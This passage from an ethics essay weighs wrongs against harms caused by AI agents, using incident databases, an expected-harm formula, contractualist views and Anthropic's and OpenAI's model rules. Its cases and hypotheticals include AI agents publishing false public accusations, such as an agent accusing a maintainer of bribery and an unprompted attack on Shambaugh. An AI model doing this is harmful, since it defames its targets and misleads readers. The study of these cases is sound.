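They argue that people who treat harms and wrongs as the same thing overlook cases where one occurs without the other. For example, an algorithm that correctly identifies which employee a company has to lay off harms that employee but wrongs nobody. They adapt an example of a wrong without harm from John Banja, in which a qualified applicant applies to two companies. The first company's algorithm rejects her because she belongs to a protected group, and the second offers her a job, which she happily accepts. She disliked the first company and would have turned down its offer. The first company still discriminated against her,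 even though the rejection did her no harm.

Diberardino and colleagues worry that people who talk only about harm understate what companies owe to those they have wronged. They advise designers to drop any system they can reasonably expect to wrong people, and otherwise to avoid wrongful harms first and then other foreseeable harms.

One of their examples is less convincing. A hospital algorithm used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, so white patients received extra help that should have gone to others. Diberardino and colleagues think the algorithm also wronged the white patients, because the system treated them unjustly too. But those patients seem to have no complaint on their own behalf beyond the objection to injustice that any citizen could make. If everyone in an unjust system counts as a victim, a record of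 wrongs will no longer show who has a personal complaint.

SB 53, *AgentDoG* and the coding rules of Allmendinger and colleagues all came after the proposal, but none has a separate entry for whether somebody was wronged. The EU's AI Act and the OECD's definitions date from about the same time as the article, so it could hardly have influenced them. Other schemes may have such an entry, and these contain partial substitutes. The OECD's list of harm types, which Allmendinger and colleagues also use, includes human or fundamental rights, and coders must file discrimination there. The rejected applicant would therefore appear in the data if the coder was willing to call her rejection a harm.

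### Why count only harm?

There are good reasons to keep wrongs out of the databases. People who disagree about what we owe each other can often agree that someone lost a job or broke a leg. If the people classifying incidents had to decide whether a post about a maintainer was unfair or merely harsh, their own moral views would affect the totals. A database that recorded every lie by a chatbot would also soon be too full to be useful.

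Counting harm also makes comparisons possible. OECD staff argue that a shared understanding of incidents would help governments coordinate their responses. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose safety records in financial filings. Showing this required a fairly uniform way of counting injuries.

Their results suggest that coders can apply such rules consistently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 100 incidents, the main AI coder and a human scored 0.92 across the labels. The two AI coders scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.76 to 0.83 on the subject of the harm. Both AI coders are Anthropic models, so they may make some of the same mistakes. The agreement is still good, but it would probably be lower if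 coders had to judge whether someone was wronged.

Harm can also be hard to classify. The three entries for DseWiki have conflicting labels for whether the agents affected businesses or the general public, and for whether the harm was economic. Such conflicts are most likely when nobody is visibly hurt.

Coders can also record more than harm without making moral judgments. The most precise figure in any of the three cases, AISI's 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, is a count of what agents did. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the count doesn't show how often a typical agent would behave this way. But anyone with the logs can check it, and it would be the same however the maintainer felt.

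A database could similarly record whether the agent lied to each person, impersonated them or published claims about them, whether they had agreed to it, and when the people responsible told them. Readers could then decide for themselves whether the person was wronged. For the Philadelphia tip, the database would show that the disclosure came 81 days later, whatever readers think of the tip's impact.

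## How should a wrong to a resilient target be weighed against greater harm to others?

Karl's AI agent falsely accused Ruth of taking bribes. If Karl decides the agent is safe enough to leave running because Ruth shrugged, he is judging everything it does by one person's reaction. The agent will go on to write about other maintainers, and neither Karl nor the agent can know how resilient they are. The same model may also be writing about strangers for thousands of other operators.

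Karl can learn very little from Ruth's calm, even about his agent's next target. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that 5% or 50% of maintainers are fragile, meaning that a false accusation would hurt them badly. The chance of a calm reaction is 95% if the lower figure is right and 50% if the higher one is. After hearing from Ruth, he should still see about a one-in-three chance that half of all maintainers are fragile. Even if the true figure is 5%, his agent's next 14 targets will more likely than not include someone fragile. He is also less likely to hear from the people his agent hurts most, since a maintainer who has given up a project in despair may not want to write to him.

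### The expected harm of one post

Karl would do better to estimate the expected harm of each post before it goes out, counting everyone it could affect. For a single act by an AI agent, the formula is:

E = p·v + (1 − p)·r + m·q·t

- p is the share of possible targets who are fragile.
- v is the harm to a fragile target, and r is the harm to a resilient one.
- m is the number of third parties the act could affect.
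- q is the chance that it harms any one of them.
- t is the size of that harm.

To see how it works, take some invented numbers. Suppose 5% of maintainers are fragile, and a false accusation does a harm of 40 to a fragile maintainer and 1 to a resilient one. Each post could also affect 200 other people, such as contributors and readers, and each of them has a 1% chance of suffering a harm of 10. The three terms are then:

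- fragile targets: 0.05 × 40 = 2
- resilient targets: 0.95 × 1 = 0.95
- third parties: 200 × 0.01 × 10 = 20

The expected harm is 22.95, but Karl sees a harm of 1 because he looks only at Ruth. Even if he had known in advance that Ruth was resilient, the total would have fallen only to 21, because her resilience doesn't reduce the expected harm to the other 200 people.

With the other numbers fixed, E equals 2.95 + 2,000q, so the result depends heavily on q:

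| Chance of harm to each third party (q) | Expected harm (E) | Share that falls on third parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 4.95 | 40% |
| 0.5% | 12.95 | 77% |
| 1% | 22.95 | 87% |
| 5% | 102.95 | 97% |

Third parties bear more than half of the expected harm once q passes about one in 680. But q is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because there is too little evidence about indirect victims to distinguish 0.1% from 5%. Karl therefore can't get a reliable total from the formula, but he can use it to see that he should worry more about who else reads the page than about how resilient his targets are.

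The formula also puts a month of lost sleep, a lost grant and a false belief about a stranger on one scale. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) argues that a harm's seriousness depends partly on how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. It sorts more than 66 types of harm into 11 categories and separates defamation and public shaming from harm to mental health. A classifier using this list could therefore record a harm to Ruth, though the list doesn't show how many damaged reputations are as bad as one breakdown.

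Finally, E covers only harms. If the agent had published accurate criticism of a project that really did take bribes, some of the 200 people would have benefited from reading it. Karl would need to subtract those benefits from E and compare the result with what would happen if the agent published nothing.

### Where does the wrong go in the sum?

The formula has no term for the fact that Karl *wronged* Ruth. There are three main ways to deal with this.

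One approach is to leave the wrong out and count only harm. This runs into trouble with Ripstein's case of an intruder who naps in a stranger's bed and leaves no trace. The intruder does no harm and gets a good rest, so this approach implies that his visit makes the world slightly better. A rule consequentialist can avoid that conclusion, since a rule that let strangers nap wherever they liked would do a lot of harm.

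Another option is to add a weight, w, for each wrong. If a false public accusation has a weight of 15, the page about Ruth counts for at least 16 even though it barely affected her. If a target's calm doesn't make the wrong smaller, w is the same for Ruth as for Ivan, who lost a month's sleep. Adding a weight fits the idea of a pro tanto wrong, because a large enough benefit can still outweigh the wrong.

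But weights also add up. Suppose a rival's agent is about to publish lies about two other maintainers, and Karl can prevent this only by publishing a lie about Ruth. The two wrongs together weigh 30 and the one against Ruth weighs 15, so on this approach he should publish it. Many people would say that Karl may not use Ruth this way, however good the cause and however little she would mind.

They think of the wrong as a constraint that limits what Karl may do to people in pursuit of any goal, including reducing the number of lies. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints. The constraint protects Ruth and Ivan equally because it protects their say in how others treat them, not their peace of mind.

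An absolute constraint is hard to believe, since it would forbid a small lie about Ruth even to save a life. Most defenders therefore allow a constraint to give way when the harm at stake is great enough. Critics ask why, if the limit is 500 units of harm, preventing 501 would justify the lie but preventing 499 would not. Defenders can answer that the limit is vague, just as nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, though some men clearly are. This seems a fair answer to the charge that any exact figure is arbitrary, but an operator writing a rule for an AI agent will still need to set the limit somewhere.

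Of these, a constraint with a limit best matches what most people think about the nap. Few would excuse the intruder because he was exceptionally tired and slept exceptionally well, but treating the wrong as a weight would excuse him if his benefit were large enough.

Anyone who gives the wrong a weight has to be careful not to count the effects on third parties twice. Karl would make this mistake if he set w at 15 partly because false accusations frighten other maintainers and mislead readers, since m·q·t already includes those effects. He could instead set w by asking how serious the wrong would be if nobody except Ruth ever heard of it. Rule consequentialists need to be especially careful, because they base Ruth's right on its public benefit. Money can also be counted twice. If Ruth's project loses a £5,000 grant that would have paid Dana's wages, the total loss is £5,000, not £10,000.

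However, counting two separate complaints is not double counting. If Karl wronged both Ruth and a reader whom the page misled, he owes each of them an apology.

### An insult now or a 2% risk

A wrong to one person has to be weighed against harm to others only when avoiding the wrong would leave someone else in danger. Most of the cases so far involve no such conflict. The attack on Shambaugh, for example, protected nobody, so the wrong to him and the danger to others were both reasons not to publish it.

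Suppose Nadia runs an AI agent that drafts warnings for a mountain rescue club. One evening the agent finds that Omar, a local guide, has recommended a walk across a slope that has become unstable. Its draft gives the right location but also falsely calls Omar a fraud who doesn't care who dies. Nadia's internet connection is failing, so she can send the draft or hold it until morning, but she can't edit it. If she sends it, she will certainly insult Omar, who she knows will laugh. If she holds it, there is a 2% chance that Elsa, who plans to walk the route at dawn, will fall and never walk again.

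Give the insult a harm of 1 and the fall a harm of 1,000. The 2% risk then has an expected harm of 20.

**Expected harm.** Someone who compares the totals will tell Nadia to send the draft, because 20 is more than 1. The usual objection is that this method lets trivial harms to many people outweigh a grave harm to one. If the draft insulted 30 resilient guides, the total would be 30, and by this method Nadia should hold it, even though each guide would suffer at most a moment's annoyance. Defenders reply that people make similar trades in their own lives, such as driving across town for better bread despite a tiny risk of death. The reply has some force, but the driver who takes the risk also gets the bread, while Elsa gets nothing from sparing the guides.

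**Priority for the worse off.** Derek Parfit used the name "priority view" for the idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Elsa would be very badly off if she fell, so a prioritarian might double the weight of her injury. The comparison is then 40 to 1, and Nadia should send the draft even if it insults all 30 guides.

The priority view also gives extra weight to the interests of resilient targets who are badly off. A maintainer whom years of abuse have made calm may be one of them.

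The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object that the view goes wrong when only one person's interests are at stake. If a stranger must choose a medical treatment that affects only Elsa, she could reasonably want the one that gives her the best prospects on average. But a prioritarian stranger would give extra weight to the worst outcomes and so choose more cautiously than she would. Some prioritarians accept this, since the risks we may take for other people can differ from those we may take for ourselves. Others avoid the problem by giving priority to people with poor *prospects* instead. But Elsa's prospects that evening are about as good as Omar's, so this version would no longer give her much extra weight.

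Contractualists compare the objections that individuals could make to a principle, one person at a time, rather than adding up harms to different people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagined a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his.

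When a harm is uncertain, contractualists disagree about whether to consider Elsa's objection to the 2% risk she faces beforehand or her objection to the broken back she might have afterwards.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view, on which we consider people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. He imagines a million children whom a virus will kill unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave every child with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The riskier vaccine gives every child better prospects, so Frick thinks we may use it, although about 1,000 children will die. By the same method, Elsa's objection has a strength of 20 and Omar's has a strength of 1, so Nadia should send the draft, whether it insults one guide or 30.

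The ex ante view has an awkward consequence when a risk is spread over many people. Suppose that 1,000 people plan to walk the route and the slope will give way under at most one of them. The chance that somebody falls is still 2%, but each walker's own chance is only one in 50,000. Each walker's objection then has a strength of only 0.02, weaker than Omar's, so on this view Nadia should hold the draft. It is hard to see why the same danger should matter so much less just because nobody knows whom it threatens.

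A defender can reply that justifying an act to each person is only one part of morality, and that Nadia also has reason to prevent injuries no matter who suffers them. This preserves the verdict, but only by bringing back the kind of aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that the view already contains hidden aggregation and has other implications that contractualists would find very hard to accept. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of acceptable but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If everyone had a fair chance beforehand, it is unclear what would justify the unlucky person's claim to compensation.

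*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting objections by objective risk instead of evidence-relative risk. On that view, Elsa would have had no complaint about an unsent warning if the slope was going to hold, but Nadia can't know on the train whether it will.

On the ex post view, the strength of an objection depends on what a person would suffer if things went badly. A walker with a broken back has an objection of 1,000. Some versions discount this by the chance that *anyone* will fall, which gives 20. Either way, the objection is far stronger than Omar's, and it stays the same whether one person or 1,000 people plan to walk the route.

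However, the ex post view appears to forbid too much. Some of the children who got Frick's riskier vaccine would die, and they would have a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg, so we would have to use the vaccine that paralyses a leg in every child. The view also seems to forbid air travel and road building, which will eventually kill somebody. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as a live option but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities that most people consider permissible. Scanlon answered that a low probability of harm reduces the care we have to take, not the strength of the victim's objection. People could hardly act if they had to avoid everything that might kill someone, so we may carry on if we take reasonable precautions. Critics can still ask whose burden is great enough to justify a death, if nobody may add up the inconvenience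 to different people.

Voorhoeve takes a middle position, limited aggregation, which lets us add up only those claims strong enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. We can test a claim's relevance by asking whether the person who has it may put it before a stranger's competing claim. A man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, so enough lost arms might outweigh one death. But he may not spare himself a headache and let the stranger die, so headaches don't count against a death at all.

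Omar could hardly insist on avoiding a laughable insult when avoiding it would mean a 2% chance that Elsa never walks again. His claim is therefore irrelevant, as are the claims of the other guides, and Nadia should send the draft. A fragile guide who would lose a month's sleep has a much stronger claim, and enough claims like that might outweigh the risk to Elsa.

Critics object that adding an option can change the choice between two others. Losing an arm is relevant when weighed against losing a life. Losing a finger may be relevant when weighed against losing an arm, but it is irrelevant when weighed against losing a life. Saving enough fingers could then take priority over saving one arm, but not if a life is also at stake. This looks irrational if a claim's importance is fixed. Voorhoeve replies that it isn't fixed, because what a person may reasonably ask for depends on what other people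 stand to lose. His reply is convincing in this case, but it leaves open how to treat a risk spread over many people. If we discount each walker's claim for risk before testing its relevance, all 1,000 claims may be excluded, as they are on the ex ante view.

With these numbers, the views compare as follows:

| View | One guide, one walker | 30 resilient guides, one walker | One guide, the same 2% spread over 1,000 walkers |
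|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Send | Hold | Send |
| Priority for the worse off (outcomes, double weight) | Send | Send | Send |
| Ex ante contractualism | Send | Send | Hold |
| Ex post contractualism | Send | Send | Send |
| Limited aggregation | Send | Send | Depends on how it treats risk |

Under all of them, Nadia should send the draft in the original case. Their answers differ only when there are more guides or more walkers, as is usual for an AI agent that writes about many people and has many readers.

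So far, the insult has counted only as a small harm. If lying about Omar breaks a constraint, Nadia would need a stronger reason to send the draft, and an expected harm of 20 is well below a limit of 500. A defender of constraints could tell her to hold the draft, or could set a lower limit for insults than for assaults, which seems sensible.

Contractualists can't just add a weight for the wrong, because they compare objections to find out whether there is a wrong. But they don't have to count Omar's objection as 1. Scanlon thought we should assess principles by the reasons that people in a given position generally have, not by the temperament of the particular person in it. Most people have strong reasons to object to false public accusations, and Omar can rely on those reasons even though he would laugh. His toughness therefore matters much less than it would if his objection counted as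 1. If the objection to a false accusation typically has a strength of 15, Omar's is still weaker than Elsa's, but not by much.

Even if Nadia was right to send the draft, she should publish a correction as soon as she can. Omar may also have a complaint about how she had set up the agent, because it could insult people in urgent warnings and she had given herself no way to delete a sentence.

### What developers tell their models

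Developers have to turn such judgements into instructions for a model that millions of people will use. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) lists factors for Claude to weigh, such as how severe a harm would be, whether the people who bear it have consented and how vulnerable they are, but gives no formula for combining them. It also asks Claude to think about the different users who might plausibly send the same request, and to choose a response that works well as a policy for all of them.

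*Living constitutions* (2026) describes the document as favouring broad values and good judgement over rigid rules, and observes that Anthropic gives an argument for every value and rule in it. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude was a fixed collection of principles from authoritative sources.

Several of Anthropic's factors correspond to parts of the formula. Severity is the size of v and t, and vulnerability is the reason to care about p. Thinking about many users at once helps avoid Karl's mistake of judging a policy by one calm person. But neither Ruth nor Shambaugh sent the agent a request, so Claude would have to picture the range of people a post might be about, as well as the range of users who might ask for it.

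OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly sets out how its GPT models should behave, relies more on rules than Claude's constitution does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's principles of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the contrast may have grown. OpenAI published the current version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

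The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A model that followed both values would think about Ivan's fragility and Dana's grant. Honesty may protect Ruth better, since a model that is truthful about what it knows would not invent a bribe, however well she could cope with the accusation.

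OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can change, from defaults, which they can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults and that firm limits apply only where people need protection. A hard rule works like a constraint, while a default is closer to a weight, except that a user can remove it by asking. For example, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. That makes sense because the user has consented to the insults, but a user who asks for a roast of Omar can't consent for him.

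The part of an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) most relevant to third parties is its treatment of side effects. A model had to keep its actions proportionate to the task and prefer reversible options that caused little disruption, including to people who were not users. It could advise a user about a difficult colleague but could not contact the colleague on its own initiative. An agent that followed this rule would not have published an attack on Shambaugh unprompted. OpenAI also listed, as an example of an error to guard against, sharing inaccurate and damaging information about a person that social media might amplify, which is a fair description of q and t.

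The 2025 version also included a rule that the model should do nothing if two of the most basic rules conflicted. This is a good policy for Ruth's case, where doing nothing would have harmed nobody, but a worse one for Nadia's, where doing nothing leaves Elsa on the slope.

OpenAI has since made the control of side effects a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although an AI model, Opus, judged that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do. Some hard limits still apply, and Mowshowitz reports a new emphasis on not exposing private information or breaking the law, which might cover a false accusation of bribery. Even if a model seems to be in a test, it must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise. This rule would have helped in several of the 2026 incidents. But OpenAI says its models do not yet fully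 follow the Spec, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

An override makes sense when the user who asks for it bears the side effects, such as the risk of losing their own files. When the side effects fall on strangers, the user is giving up a protection that other people needed. If Karl told his agent to ignore side effects, he would be waiving a safeguard meant for Ruth, Ivan and their readers.
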